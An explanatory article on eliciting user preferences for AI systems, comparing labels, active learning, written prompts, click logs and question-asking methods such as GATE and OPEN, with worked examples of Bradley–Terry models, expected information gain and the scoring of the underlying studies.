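# Asking users what they want or inferring it from their behaviour: questions, labels, active learning and written prompts compared

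## Ways to tell an AI system what you want

Preference elicitation means getting information about what a person wants, by asking for labels, a description or answers to questions, so that a system can act on it. News apps need this information to recommend articles, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, need it before they spend that person's money. People rarely have this information ready to give. They may not know which features of an article matter to them or how they would trade them off, and they cannot foresee every case the system will have to handle.

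A reader of online news might like science, especially artificial intelligence and space, but have no interest in finance. She might play tennis and read a lot about it, but not care about any other sport. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) use a similar reader in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* to illustrate what different methods pick up and miss.

Until recently, the usual approach was supervised learning from labels. The app picks articles at random from an archive, she answers yes or no to each, and a model learns from her answers. Each label is easy to give, but many are wasted because she may reject a dozen finance reports before seeing a tennis story.

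Pool-based active learning uses the same archive and the same yes-or-no labels, but the system picks each article based on what her answer should add to the earlier ones. In the illustration, she rejects a piece on college sports stars and accepts a tennis result. Together, those labels distinguish an interest in tennis from an interest in sport in general, but they don't show why tennis interests her. She might follow the professional circuit or want a better serve, and a match report alone doesn't give the predictor (the model that predicts her judgement on new articles) enough information to distinguish the two.

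She could instead write a paragraph about what she wants, called a user-written prompt. In it, she mentions science, AI and outer space, and adds that she doesn't care whether the stock market is going up. These few lines cover many topics, but she left out tennis because she didn't think of it.

In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model asks the user questions, basing each one on her earlier answers. It might start by asking for a topic she likes and one she doesn't, then ask about her hobbies, and she mentions tennis. It can then ask about other sports and where she gets her news.

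Finally, the app can record what she opens without asking her anything. After a month, the log might contain plenty of tennis, a little science and several celebrity stories that she would never have mentioned in a paragraph about her tastes.

### Sorting the methods

Li and colleagues classify methods that ask users for input by whether they are passive or interactive and by the form of the input. A method is passive if the user supplies everything at once, and interactive if later queries depend on earlier answers. The input can be labelled examples or free text.

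| | Examples | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Supervised learning from labels | User-written prompt |
| Interactive | Pool-based active learning | GATE |

Each cell of the table covers a broad range of methods. Supervised learning from labels, for example, includes both rating a chatbot's responses on a scale and picking the better of two. The columns are also less distinct than they appear in the table. In one variant of GATE, the language model invents articles and asks whether the user would want to read them, which looks a lot like labelling. Li and colleagues still count it as free-form, since the model can generate any case and the user can answer at any length. They tested the classification by giving each participant up to five minutes with one method.

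A click log doesn't fit in this table because the user has answered no query. It is a kind of implicit feedback, evidence of preference that people leave without being asked. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general way to interpret such evidence, which is to treat the behaviour as a choice from a set of options by someone who tends to pick what is better for them. The learner then needs to know what the options were and what outcome each one corresponds to. In their example, a person can switch off a robot or do nothing and let it carry on. Switching it off therefore expresses a preference for the robot stopping where it is over completing its planned path.

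The same account covers deliberate feedback. A comparison is a choice between two options the person can see, and an instruction is a choice among the things the person could have said. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies this account to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

For clicks, both of the things the learner needs are uncertain. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody observes the set of options, the learner may assume the wrong set and draw the wrong conclusion. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audits six months of logs from a working mobile news app. The logs hold the recommendation lists that the app generated for each user and day, but not which headlines appeared on the screen. If our reader didn't click on a story about a new telescope, she may have rejected it or never seen it. Many clicks also came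 by other routes, such as search, notifications or category tabs. A click records that someone opened an article, but not how long they stayed or how much they read.

### Effort against accuracy

What makes one method better than another? Li and colleagues write the aim as a quantity to minimise:

α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the specification, which is whatever the user has supplied, such as a set of labels, a paragraph or a transcript of answers. C(s) is the effort the user took to produce it, which could be measured in minutes or words typed. The function f gives the user's judgement on any case, and f̂(s) is the system's estimate of f, derived from the specification. A is the distance between f and f̂(s), so lower is better. A simple version of A averages the gap between them over articles. If the user would say yes, which counts as 1, and the predictor gives a yes a probability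 of 0.8, the gap on that article is 0.2. The weights α and β set how much effort matters relative to error. The full formula averages all this over users and the specifications they might produce.

The weights can change which method has the lower, and so better, total. Suppose, with invented numbers and β = 1, that answering questions takes the reader five minutes and leaves a distance of 0.30, while writing a paragraph takes two minutes and leaves a distance of 0.35. If each minute of her time adds 0.01 to the total, the questions are better, at 0.35 against 0.37. If each minute adds 0.03, the paragraph is better, at 0.41 against 0.45. A click log takes almost none of her time, so it can be worth using even if it predicts rather badly.

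In their experiments, Li and colleagues fix the time limit and compare how well the predictors do, rather than minimising this sum. This is sensible because they do not have to decide how much weight to give a minute of somebody's attention, but a ranking of methods at five minutes need not hold for a user who will give only one.

### Stated and revealed preference

The f in the formula is a person's true judgement of every article. Nobody can look that up, so a study has to use something observable in its place, and the two main options are stated and revealed preferences. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) defines stated preferences as what users say they want and value, and revealed preferences as what their behaviour suggests they want and value.

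Labels fall somewhere between the two. "I like science" is a general statement about oneself, while "Would you read this article?" asks for a statement about a concrete case. The headline may remind the reader of things she would have left out of a paragraph about her interests. However, she can say yes to a long report on water policy without having to read it, whereas opening the report takes time that she could have spent on something else.

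Studies differ in whether they test an AI system against what people say they want or what they choose. Li and colleagues used stated judgements: after the elicitation stage, participants marked whether they would like to read each of a set of articles. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had people choose between lotteries that could determine a real bonus payment, then tested whether AI agents could predict a later round of those choices. They did not tell participants that this later round would be the test. Had participants known, they might have made choices to match the instructions they had written earlier, which would have brought the test closer to measuring stated preferences.

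The choice between labels and clicks as the measure of accuracy can decide which method scores better. Suppose a test has ten headlines and our reader says yes to four of them, all on science or tennis. In the app she opens two of those four, along with three celebrity stories that she had marked no. A predictor that reproduced her statements perfectly would score ten out of ten on the labels and five out of ten on the clicks. One that reproduced her clicks perfectly would score ten on the clicks and five on the labels.

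Even with the same kind of evidence, how closely users' stated interests appear to match their behaviour can depend on the measure. For 698 users of the news app, Park compared the interests they had selected with the categories they clicked on. One measure checks whether the category a user clicked most is among the selected interests. Another compares the selected interests with the user's three most-clicked categories, dividing the number of categories in both sets by the number in at least one. Someone who selected ten interests and never clicked outside them would pass the first test but could score no more than 0.3 out of 1 on the second. Park found that selected interests matched clicks better than chance would but covered only some of the categories people opened most, so neither the list of interests nor the record of clicks can replace the other.

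One argument that statements are closer than choices to what a person really wants is that statements come from reflection. Kim and colleagues found young social media users who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, and who blamed feeds that ranked for engagement. The study had only 20 participants and deliberately excluded people without such a gap, so it doesn't show how common the gap is, but it makes it hard to treat every click as an endorsement. The argument for choices is that people are often bad at putting their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would never have chosen but hadn't thought to rule out. It seems fair to treat both statements and choices as evidence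 about f, each with its own errors, and to check which of the two the predictor had to match in any given result.

### Comparing two things at a time

A label can also say which of two options a person prefers. This is a pairwise comparison, and people often find it easier than giving a score, since they do not have to decide what a seven out of ten means. To learn from such labels, a system needs a formula that connects them to how much the person values each option. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

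P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(a) − v(b)))

Here v(a) and v(b) are the values of the two options, e is the constant 2.718…, and P is the probability that the person picks a. If the values are equal, P is 0.5. If a is worth 2 more than b, P is 1/(1 + e^−2), which is about 1/1.135, or 0.88. A difference of 4 raises P to about 0.98. Under this model, people sometimes pick the option they value less, mostly when the two values are close.

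*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to news articles. It treats an article's value as the sum of the weights for its features, such as discussing science or politics. Say our reader's weight for science is 1.5 and her weight for finance is −0.5. An article purely about science is then worth 2 more to her than one purely about finance, and the model predicts that she will choose it about 88 times in 100. The weights can also be inferred from her choices. Handa and colleagues pick each new comparison by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty on average.

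Jeon and colleagues use a slightly more general version, which multiplies the values by a coefficient for how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when the coefficient is zero and always picks the better option when it is very high. If the coefficient is 0.5, the same difference of 2 gives a probability of only 0.73.

Comparisons can't show whether a reader wants to read either article. The formula depends only on the difference between the two values, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A reader who would gladly read either article and a reader who would read neither can give the same answers. To decide whether to send a notification at all, the app needs other information, such as yes-or-no labels.

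Language-model developers use the same mathematics on a larger scale. They use preference labels to train a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people are expected to like them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. For each pair of responses in the data, training penalises the model by −log P, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the response that the human chose. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Developers then train the main language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a further penalty for moving away from its starting point. The score is only a proxy for what people like, and Lambert notes that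 training too hard to raise it leads to over-optimisation.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without the separate reward model. Under the usual training objective, the reward for a response can be written in terms of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was. This expression includes a term that is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between rewards that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Developers can apply the resulting loss directly to the language model. It makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO changes how a model learns from comparisons, but people still have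 to supply the same labels.

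## A five-minute comparison of questions, labels and written prompts

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people for their five-minute test and measured how well a language model could then predict each person's judgements on new cases. They registered the experiments and analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick whichever comparison favoured their own method. The preprint came out in October 2023 and the peer-reviewed version in 2025, but the main experiment used the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 both asked the questions and predicted the judgements.

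Each participant worked on one of three subjects. The news group later saw 16 pieces from popular online newspapers and magazines, each with its website, title and a one-paragraph description, and marked whether they would like to read them. The moral reasoning group judged 28 situations in which someone wants to steal a loaf of bread, for example because they are hungry or because somebody first stole it from them. The remaining participants judged whether each of 54 strings of text looked like a reasonably well-formatted email address.

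The email task aimed to find out what a layperson believes about valid addresses, as a teacher might want to do before explaining the rules. The study therefore marked GPT-4 against people's own answers rather than the published standard that defines valid addresses. In the preprint, Li and colleagues had presented the same task as a way to gather software requirements. The researchers wrote the addresses and the bread scenarios themselves and deliberately included awkward cases, such as addresses with foreign-language characters.

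### Six methods, one predictor

In GATE, GPT-4 received a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and was told to write whatever would reveal the most beyond what the user had already said. There were three variants. In generative active learning, GPT-4 made up examples for the user to judge, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine". In the second variant, it asked only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health and wellness. In the third, it asked open-ended questions, such as what the user does in their free time and why. Users could answer at any length in all three. The researchers had also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but dropped this because the model sometimes repeated itself, or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the task.

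GPT-4 is instructed to ask the most informative question, but this procedure doesn't measure how informative a question is. OPEN, the method of Handa and colleagues, does so by calculating expected information gain. For news, GPT-4 was also told to favour breadth over depth and never to assume that an answer was complete. People who wrote a paragraph about their tastes were asked to be detailed but weren't reminded to cover many topics. Some of GATE's advantage on news could come from these extra instructions rather than from the questioning.

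The baselines were written prompts, supervised learning from labels and pool-based active learning. For supervised learning, participants labelled random articles from the 160,000 in the Microsoft News Dataset until time ran out.

The active learner drew on the same collection. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, sorted the articles into 15 clusters, and the learner took an article from each cluster in turn. This guarantees variety, but the user's answers don't affect which article comes next. If one cluster was mostly finance, a reader who had already rejected several finance stories would still get another when that cluster's turn came. This is a weak version of active learning, because the method's usual appeal is that it stops asking questions whose answers it can already predict.

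Li and colleagues had some grounds for the choice, since earlier research had found little difference between ways of selecting examples for a language model to read. They also ran their own trial, in which GPT-4 played the users, and compared choosing articles at random, choosing them for variety, and choosing the one whose answer a smaller model was least sure about. All three methods did about equally well, with variety perhaps slightly ahead. But the trial stopped after five turns, so it doesn't show whether a learner that reacts to answers would do better over a longer session.

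Both kinds of labelling appeared only in the news task, because the other two tasks had no ready-made pools of examples. The number of people in each group was as follows.

| Method | Articles | Bread theft | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 30 | – | – |
| Active learning | 31 | – | – |
| Written prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| GATE: invented examples | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| GATE: yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
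| GATE: open-ended questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

The last step was the same for every method. GPT-4 read the user's specification and then a test case, and estimated the probability that the user would say yes.

### How the study scored a prediction

The main score is p(correct), the probability that the predictor assigned to the answer the user chose. It is one minus the gap between judgement and prediction in the cost formula, so higher is better.

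The researchers asked GPT-4 for probabilities instead of counting how many yes-or-no answers it got right. When they asked for yes-or-no predictions in pilot runs, it sometimes gave the same answer for the whole test set. Probabilities preserve more information, since 0.45 and 0.05 would both have become "no".

The score rewards overconfidence. Suppose a reader likes seven in ten articles of a certain kind and the predictor can't identify which seven. If it answers 0.7 every time, its average p(correct) is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. If it answers 1 every time, the average is 0.7. A method could therefore raise p(correct) by making GPT-4's answers more extreme, without improving its ability to tell the articles apart.

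Li and colleagues also wanted to reward methods that learn quickly. They had GPT-4 repeat its predictions using the transcript up to the end of each minute, and plotted the average gain in p(correct) over its predictions before the user had said anything. Their main result is the area under that curve. For example, a method that gains 0.10 during the first minute and then stays there scores 0.45, with a triangle of area 0.05 from the first minute and 0.40 from the other four. A method that gains a steady 0.02 a minute reaches the same 0.10 by the end but scores 0.25, the area of a single triangle.

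According to the preprint, Li and colleagues subtracted the time people spent waiting for GPT-4 to respond, then carried the last score forward to the five-minute mark. If someone spent one of their five minutes waiting, the curve would cover four minutes of their own time and stay flat for the fifth. This is reasonable for measuring the user's effort, but for a user who minds the wait, it makes the questions look quicker than they were. On the other hand, waiting left people in the GATE groups with less time to answer than people writing a paragraph had to write.

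### Results by subject

The table compares asking questions against no elicitation, where GPT-4 predicts from general knowledge alone, to show whether asking helped at all. It also compares asking against the baselines, to show whether asking helped more than labels or a paragraph would have. Both comparisons use the area under the curve. "Significant" means that a gap at least that large would turn up less than one time in 20 if the two methods were equally good.

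| Subject | GATE against no elicitation | Open-ended questions against the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three variants significantly better | Significantly better than written prompts, random labels and active learning |
| Bread theft | All three variants significantly better | About level with written prompts |
| Emails | All better, but only invented examples significantly so | Better than written prompts |

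The result was clearest for news articles. Open-ended questions beat every alternative, including both kinds of labelling, and at least one other GATE variant also beat the baselines. This fits the example of the tennis player, who can name a hobby in a few words, while random headlines might not touch on it for many minutes.

Both people's answers to questions and the paragraphs they wrote clearly gave GPT-4 information about their views on bread theft. The preprint also reports that yes-or-no questions scored higher than written prompts in all three subjects, although the moral reasoning groups were too small to show whether the difference there was real.

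The abstract of the 2025 version describes GATE as significantly outperforming existing methods on emails, but the only existing method in that task was the written prompt, which did slightly worse than no elicitation. A method could therefore beat written prompts by a clear margin without learning much from the user. The open-ended questions had no significant advantage over asking nothing, so the comparison with written prompts alone makes GATE's email result look better than it was.

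In the preprint, Li and colleagues reported that GATE outperformed written prompts in seven of ten settings by the area under the curve and in six of ten by the absolute score. A designer who replaces a text box with a chatbot therefore cannot assume an improvement in every case.

### Softer results on other measures

The differences between the methods are smaller when only their scores after five minutes are compared. GATE still generally scored higher, but the gaps were not always significant. Li and colleagues infer that questions reach a good level sooner and then add little. If so, questions have the greatest advantage for a user who will spend only a minute or two, and less for one who is willing to write for five. The experiment can't show whether written prompts would have caught up after ten minutes.

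They also report AUROC, which for a single user is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen article the user wanted than to a randomly chosen article the user rejected. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so making them more extreme without changing their order doesn't raise the score. GATE again tended to come out ahead, but the gains were smaller and varied much more from person to person, and significance was harder to establish. This is partly because the test was small. A participant who wanted four of the 16 articles provides only 48 pairs to compare, and moving one article in the order can change several of those pairs at once.

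The loss was largest for open-ended questions, which had the best headline result. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's probabilities were inconsistent, so that a 0.6 for one article might mean the same as a 0.7 for another. Alternatively, a rich transcript about somebody's hobbies may have pushed GPT-4's probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which would raise p(correct) as long as its predictions were usually right, but leave AUROC unchanged. The scores fit either explanation. An app that has to choose the best five articles out of hundreds depends on the ranking, and the evidence that open-ended questions improve ranking is weaker than the headline result suggests.

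People disagreed about many of the test cases but agreed about many others, which limited how much any method could gain. The average entropy of the answers was 0.77 bits, where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split. A question has about that entropy when a little over three-quarters of people give the same answer. A predictor that knew only the most popular answer to each question would therefore already do fairly well, and elicitation could help only with the answers it got wrong.

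#### Other models

The researchers later had GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4, make the predictions from the same transcripts. Open-ended questions still beat all the baselines significantly on articles, and the moral reasoning results looked much as before, but on emails the open-ended questions fell behind. GPT-4o seems to have taken mistaken answers more literally. One participant, asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, said no, then later accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4 had predicted a yes for that address despite the earlier answer, while GPT-4o predicted a no. A newer model may therefore be a worse predictor for this purpose if it follows users' mistaken answers more closely.

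They also tried Mixtral, one of the strongest open-weight models in early 2024, on the news task. It did about as well as GPT-4 at both asking and predicting, so the news result doesn't depend on one company's model. But in one transcript, after the user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for well over ten turns. When the user eventually asked to talk about running, Mixtral asked whether they had read about how running builds resilience in post-apocalyptic scenarios.

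#### Effort

Participants rated how mentally demanding their method was on a scale from 1 to 7. They found the GATE methods no more demanding than writing a prompt, and judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions were the easiest tasks. Open-ended questions, which gave the best predictions on news, were not among the methods that saved the most effort. A designer who gives effort a high weight might therefore prefer yes-or-no questions, even at some loss of accuracy. People who wrote a prompt rated "writing your answer", while everyone else rated "interacting with the chatbot", so the two groups' ratings may not be directly comparable.

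### Why written prompts failed on emails

GPT-4 can recognise a valid email address fairly well without any information from the user. A written prompt can improve its predictions only if it matches the user's later judgements, and some prompts didn't. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". A model that follows the participant's rule gets that case wrong, but it would probably have got it right without the prompt.

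Li and colleagues say the dip below no elicitation might be noise, which is quite possible with 26 people. The instructions may also have made things worse. People writing about emails were urged to be as detailed as they could and to imagine writing a regular expression, a strict pattern that software uses to check text. Trying to think in strict patterns will probably lead people to write rules that are stricter than their own intuitions.

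Asking questions doesn't remove this problem, because users who are asked about a rule still reply with a rule, as the answer about the full stop shows. When users judge a made-up address, they react to a specific string, which is also what the test asked them to do. This may explain why invented examples were the only variant that did significantly better than no elicitation on emails. The group had only 20 people, so this is only a plausible reading, but it suggests that concrete cases suit subjects where people can recognise what they accept but can't state it.

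Participants also overestimated how much their prompts had covered. People who had written about their taste in articles rated the coverage of their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average before the test, and 3.9 after they had seen the test articles. For moral judgements, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. The two ratings used slightly different wording, and they measure how people felt about their text, not how well GPT-4 could use it. Still, the 1.4-point drop for articles is large, and it is what one would expect if people write down the interests that come to mind and have no way to notice the ones they leave out.

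This is a problem for any product that relies on a custom instructions box. Users who think their instructions are complete have no reason to add to them, and may find out what is missing only when the system gets something wrong.

For news articles, the questions probably helped more by reminding people of interests they already had, such as the tennis that our reader left out of her paragraph, than by making them think of things they had never considered. GATE had its clearest lead on articles, yet participants said it raised fewer new considerations there than on moral reasoning and emails.

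Questioning could also have changed what people wanted, which would make any improvement in prediction less welcome. To check, the researchers compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after GATE with the share who said yes after writing a prompt, and found them similar. This suggests that questioning did not push people in one general direction. The comparison would miss changes that cancel out, such as one reader becoming interested in cookery while another lost interest.

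### Testing the inference

Suppose a news app is deciding whether to replace its labelling screen with a chatbot. The experiment supports the switch, but several features of its design put labels at a disadvantage.

GPT-4 had to infer what a person liked from labels in its prompt, without being trained on them. A person who spends ten seconds on each description would produce about 30 labels in five minutes. This setup tests how well a language model can generalise from a short list of examples, and a classifier built to learn from labels might do better or worse with the same list. The labelled articles also came from a different collection from the 16 test articles. A real app would collect labels on the same sort of article that it later recommends, which should make each label more useful.

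The groups were also small. With 30 people in each, the usual approximation gives a test an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. For the email groups of 19 and 26, the figure is about 0.85. The lack of a significant difference on moral reasoning therefore doesn't show that questions and paragraphs are equally good, because the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either. False positives are also a risk. The researchers compared each GATE variant with each baseline, which makes 15 comparisons over the three subjects. If there were no real differences, that many tests at the 0.05 level would produce a little under one false positive on average. The news result is safer than this suggests, because it also held when GPT-4o made the predictions, though those predictions came from the same people's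 transcripts.

All the participants were in the United States and spoke English. The moral test was about a single act, a design Li and colleagues call very simplistic.

The test also used stated judgements. This is hardly a weakness for emails and bread theft, where the judgement is what the system is meant to predict, but it is a real limitation for news, because nobody checked which articles participants would open. Someone who has just told a chatbot that she loves science may well say yes to a science article a minute later, partly to be consistent. Participants could look back at their earlier answers while they marked the test cases. The instructions told them to follow their intuition if the two clashed, but the researchers couldn't verify that they did. Participants also knew from the start that the second part would show how well a chatbot had learned their preferences. Ellis and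 Huang's lottery experiment avoided this problem.

#### A comparison with trained labels

An independent experiment addresses some of the doubts about labels. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person used three systems in random order, for 15 minutes each. One learned from labels, one applied keyword rules, and one passed written prompts to GPT-4 as of November 2023. The labelling system trained a classifier on the user's labels and chose the next comments based on how unsure the classifier was about them, so the user's answers affected which comments came next. Each participant had already marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", which were used to test the filters.

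The researchers measured recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed, and precision, the share of removed comments that the user wanted removed. They combined the two into a score called F1, which is high only when both are high. Written prompts scored 0.159 higher than labels on F1 after five minutes and 0.141 higher after 15 minutes. Both differences were significant. The two methods did not differ significantly at either point on accuracy, the share of all comments that the filter sorted correctly.

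These results are compatible. On average, participants wanted to keep 65 of the 100 comments, so a filter that removed nothing would be 65% accurate but useless. If a filter removes more comments and half of the extra removals are correct, its recall rises but its accuracy stays the same. Which method is better then depends on whether the user minds seeing abuse more than losing harmless comments.

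So labels can do worse than written prompts even with a trained classifier and a proper active learner, at least in sessions of this length. But people writing prompts in this study had more support than those in the GATE experiment, who wrote a single paragraph unaided. They could see what their filter did to real comments, revise the prompt, add examples and get help with the wording. They had also just labelled 100 comments, so they knew what the comments were like. That preparation probably helped the prompts a good deal, given how far the coverage ratings fell in the GATE study once people saw the test articles.

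Wang and colleagues also found limits similar to those of GATE. On average the written prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, and participants then struggled to refine them. Participants found labelling less demanding and less frustrating than writing prompts, and it suited people who could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't define one. But one participant, who wanted to remove calls for violence, couldn't find enough of them in the pool to label. A model that invents examples could get round that, but none of the three systems asked the user questions, so the study provides no direct evidence about GATE.

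#### Later models

As of October 2026, no replication with human participants and models from 2025 or 2026 was known. The result of one is hard to predict, because better models might ask better questions but might also learn more from a written paragraph. The ranking of methods can also change with the predictor, as GPT-4o's trouble with mistaken answers shows.

Follow-up work has mostly trained models to ask better questions, as in STaR-GATE, and has not repeated the original test. In *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026), for instance, one language model plays the user from a written persona, another asks the questions, and GPT-4 judges the final responses, so no human user judges whether the system understood them. Li and colleagues had also tried simulated users, with GPT-4 answering from short personas. The methods that did well with simulated users also tended to do well with people on articles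 and emails, but the simulation did not predict the human results on moral reasoning.

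## Choosing each question by how much it should reveal

GATE lets GPT-4 choose each question, whereas OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language) calculates how much each possible question should reveal. In OPEN, Handa and colleagues use GPT-4 for language tasks, such as listing topics and phrasing questions, and a separate statistical model to choose what to ask and track what the answers imply. All of OPEN's questions are pairwise comparisons, for instance between an article about science and one about sport.

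### Topics and starting beliefs

OPEN first prompts GPT-4 for ten topics that might affect which news articles people choose to read. In the study, these included science and the environment, sports and recreation, and business and finance. OPEN treats each topic as a feature and tries to learn its weight.

The statistical model also needs a prior, a set of beliefs about the weights before the reader has answered anything. OPEN gives each weight a bell curve centred on zero, so liking and disliking the topic start out equally likely. GPT-4 ranks the topics by how likely they are to interest the reader, and the curves get narrower further down the ranking because Handa and colleagues assume that readers differ more over important topics. The prior therefore gives a fairly high probability that the reader is close to indifferent to a topic near the bottom. If GPT-4 has ranked a reader's favourite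 topic last, OPEN will estimate that questions about it would reveal little, and may be slow to ask one.

Exact calculations with ten unknown weights are impractical, so OPEN uses a sample of imaginary readers, each with their own ten weights. Handa and colleagues call these readers personas.

### Expected information gain

OPEN measures its uncertainty about the reader as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Two equally likely personas give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which the answer should reduce this entropy:

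EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) · H(θ | y, q)

q is the question, θ is the reader's weights and y is a possible answer. H(θ) is the current entropy, and H(θ | y, q) is the entropy that would remain after answer y. The sum covers the possible answers, each weighted by its probability, because OPEN has to choose the question before the reader answers.

Suppose there are only two possible personas, equally likely. One values science at 2 and sport at 0, and the other values science at 0 and sport at 2. OPEN scores the question "Science or sport?" Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first persona picks science 88% of the time and the second picks it 12% of the time. If the reader picks science, the probability that she matches the first persona rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The entropy falls from 1 bit to −(0.88 log₂ 0.88 + 0.12 log₂ 0.12), or about 0.53 bits. It would fall by the same amount if she picked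 sport, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.53, or about 0.47 bits.

Now suppose OPEN evaluates a question that offers an article on both science and sport against one on finance. Both personas value the first article at 2 and the second at 0, so either would pick the first 88% of the time. The two personas remain equally likely whatever the reader answers, so the gain is zero. Her choice is still uncertain, but only because people's choices are partly random. A good question is one that different plausible readers would answer differently, and that each would answer fairly predictably.

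OPEN searches for the best question among all the comparisons it can build. Each option combines two of the ten topics, so there are 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs to compare. Handa and colleagues chose these numbers after early tests, to balance how much a question reveals against the effort of answering it. The calculation ignores the reader's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) derives expected information gain as a special case of a broader formula, and one condition for that case is that asking carries no penalty.

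### From an answer to a prediction

The selected comparison is a pair of topic lists. GPT-4 turns it into a question and writes a headline and a one-sentence description of an invented article for each option. The reader then chooses A or B.

OPEN updates the probability of each persona with Bayes' rule. It multiplies that probability by the probability that the persona would have given the reader's answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, after the reader picks science, the two personas have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Asking the same question again would now have an expected gain of only 0.21 bits, so a question about another topic would probably be better.

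With a whole sample of personas, OPEN fits a new bell curve to the reweighted sample and draws fresh personas from it. Without this step, a few personas would soon take up nearly all the probability. But a bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent two separate possibilities. It would blur the science lover and the sport lover into a range of readers, including many who like both moderately.

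To predict a choice between two real articles, OPEN first has GPT-4 score each article on the ten topics. It then averages the Bradley–Terry probabilities over the personas and predicts that the reader will choose the article with the higher average. After one answer in the example, the probability that the reader would choose a science article over a sport article is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79.

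### Testing questions and predictors separately

Handa and colleagues copied the five-minute format of the GATE study, but their participants then chose between the two articles in each of 15 pairs. The researchers took the headlines and opening lines of 30 *New York Times* articles, on subjects from weekly cooking ideas to the conflict in Myanmar, and paired the articles at random. They used GPT-4 as the language model throughout.

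They varied who chose the questions and who predicted the answers. The table gives the number of participants for each combination they tested.

| Questions | OPEN's statistical model predicts | GPT-4 predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons chosen by OPEN | 44 | 44 |
| Comparisons chosen by GPT-4 | 48 | 41 |
| Open-ended questions from GPT-4 | – | 39 |
| OPEN's comparisons as raw feature lists | 39 | – |

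As in the GATE study, the score was the area under a curve of improvement over time. But here the curve tracked accuracy, the share of the 15 choices that the system predicted correctly, so a predictor couldn't raise its score just by becoming more confident.

The full OPEN system scored best. When OPEN's model made the predictions, OPEN's comparisons worked better than those GPT-4 had chosen, so calculating the information gain did improve the questions. But GPT-4 predicted less well than OPEN's model from OPEN's comparisons because it couldn't make full use of the answers, which limited the benefit of better questions.

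With GPT-4 as the predictor, open-ended questions far outperformed both kinds of comparison. A likely reason is that a choice between A and B carries at most one bit and has to be interpreted alongside all the earlier choices. OPEN's model combines these choices by arithmetic, but GPT-4 seems to have combined them poorly from a transcript. If our reader types that she likes science and plays tennis, GPT-4 can use this straight away, but OPEN's model can't read the sentence. A ranking of question types therefore holds only for the predictor it was tested with. Handa and colleagues suggest combining open-ended questions with OPEN's way of tracking weights, but didn't build such a system.

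The scoring may have favoured OPEN's predictor. Handa and colleagues measured each system's improvement over its accuracy before the first answer. At that point OPEN's weights are centred on zero, so its predictions should be little better than chance, while GPT-4 can use general knowledge about which articles are popular. OPEN's predictor therefore probably had more room to improve. This doesn't affect comparisons between questions that share a predictor, but it makes the gap between the two predictors harder to interpret.

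The test also used comparisons, as OPEN's questions did, so the scores don't reflect a comparison's inability to show whether a reader wants either article.

### What readers couldn't tell the system

At the end of the study, participants ranked the ten topics by how much they cared about each. Handa and colleagues turned these rankings into weights, with either equal steps between ranks or steps that grew exponentially, and used them to predict the participants' choices. Neither version predicted the choices well, and OPEN's learned weights did better.

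A ranking doesn't show how far apart its items are. Say a reader ranks science first, food second and politics third, and has to choose between an article about science and one about food and politics. Her ranking fits weights of 3, 2 and 1, which make the two articles tie at 3. It also fits weights of 4, 2 and 1, which favour the science article by 4 to 3, and weights of 2, 1.9 and 1.8, which favour the other article by 3.7 to 2.

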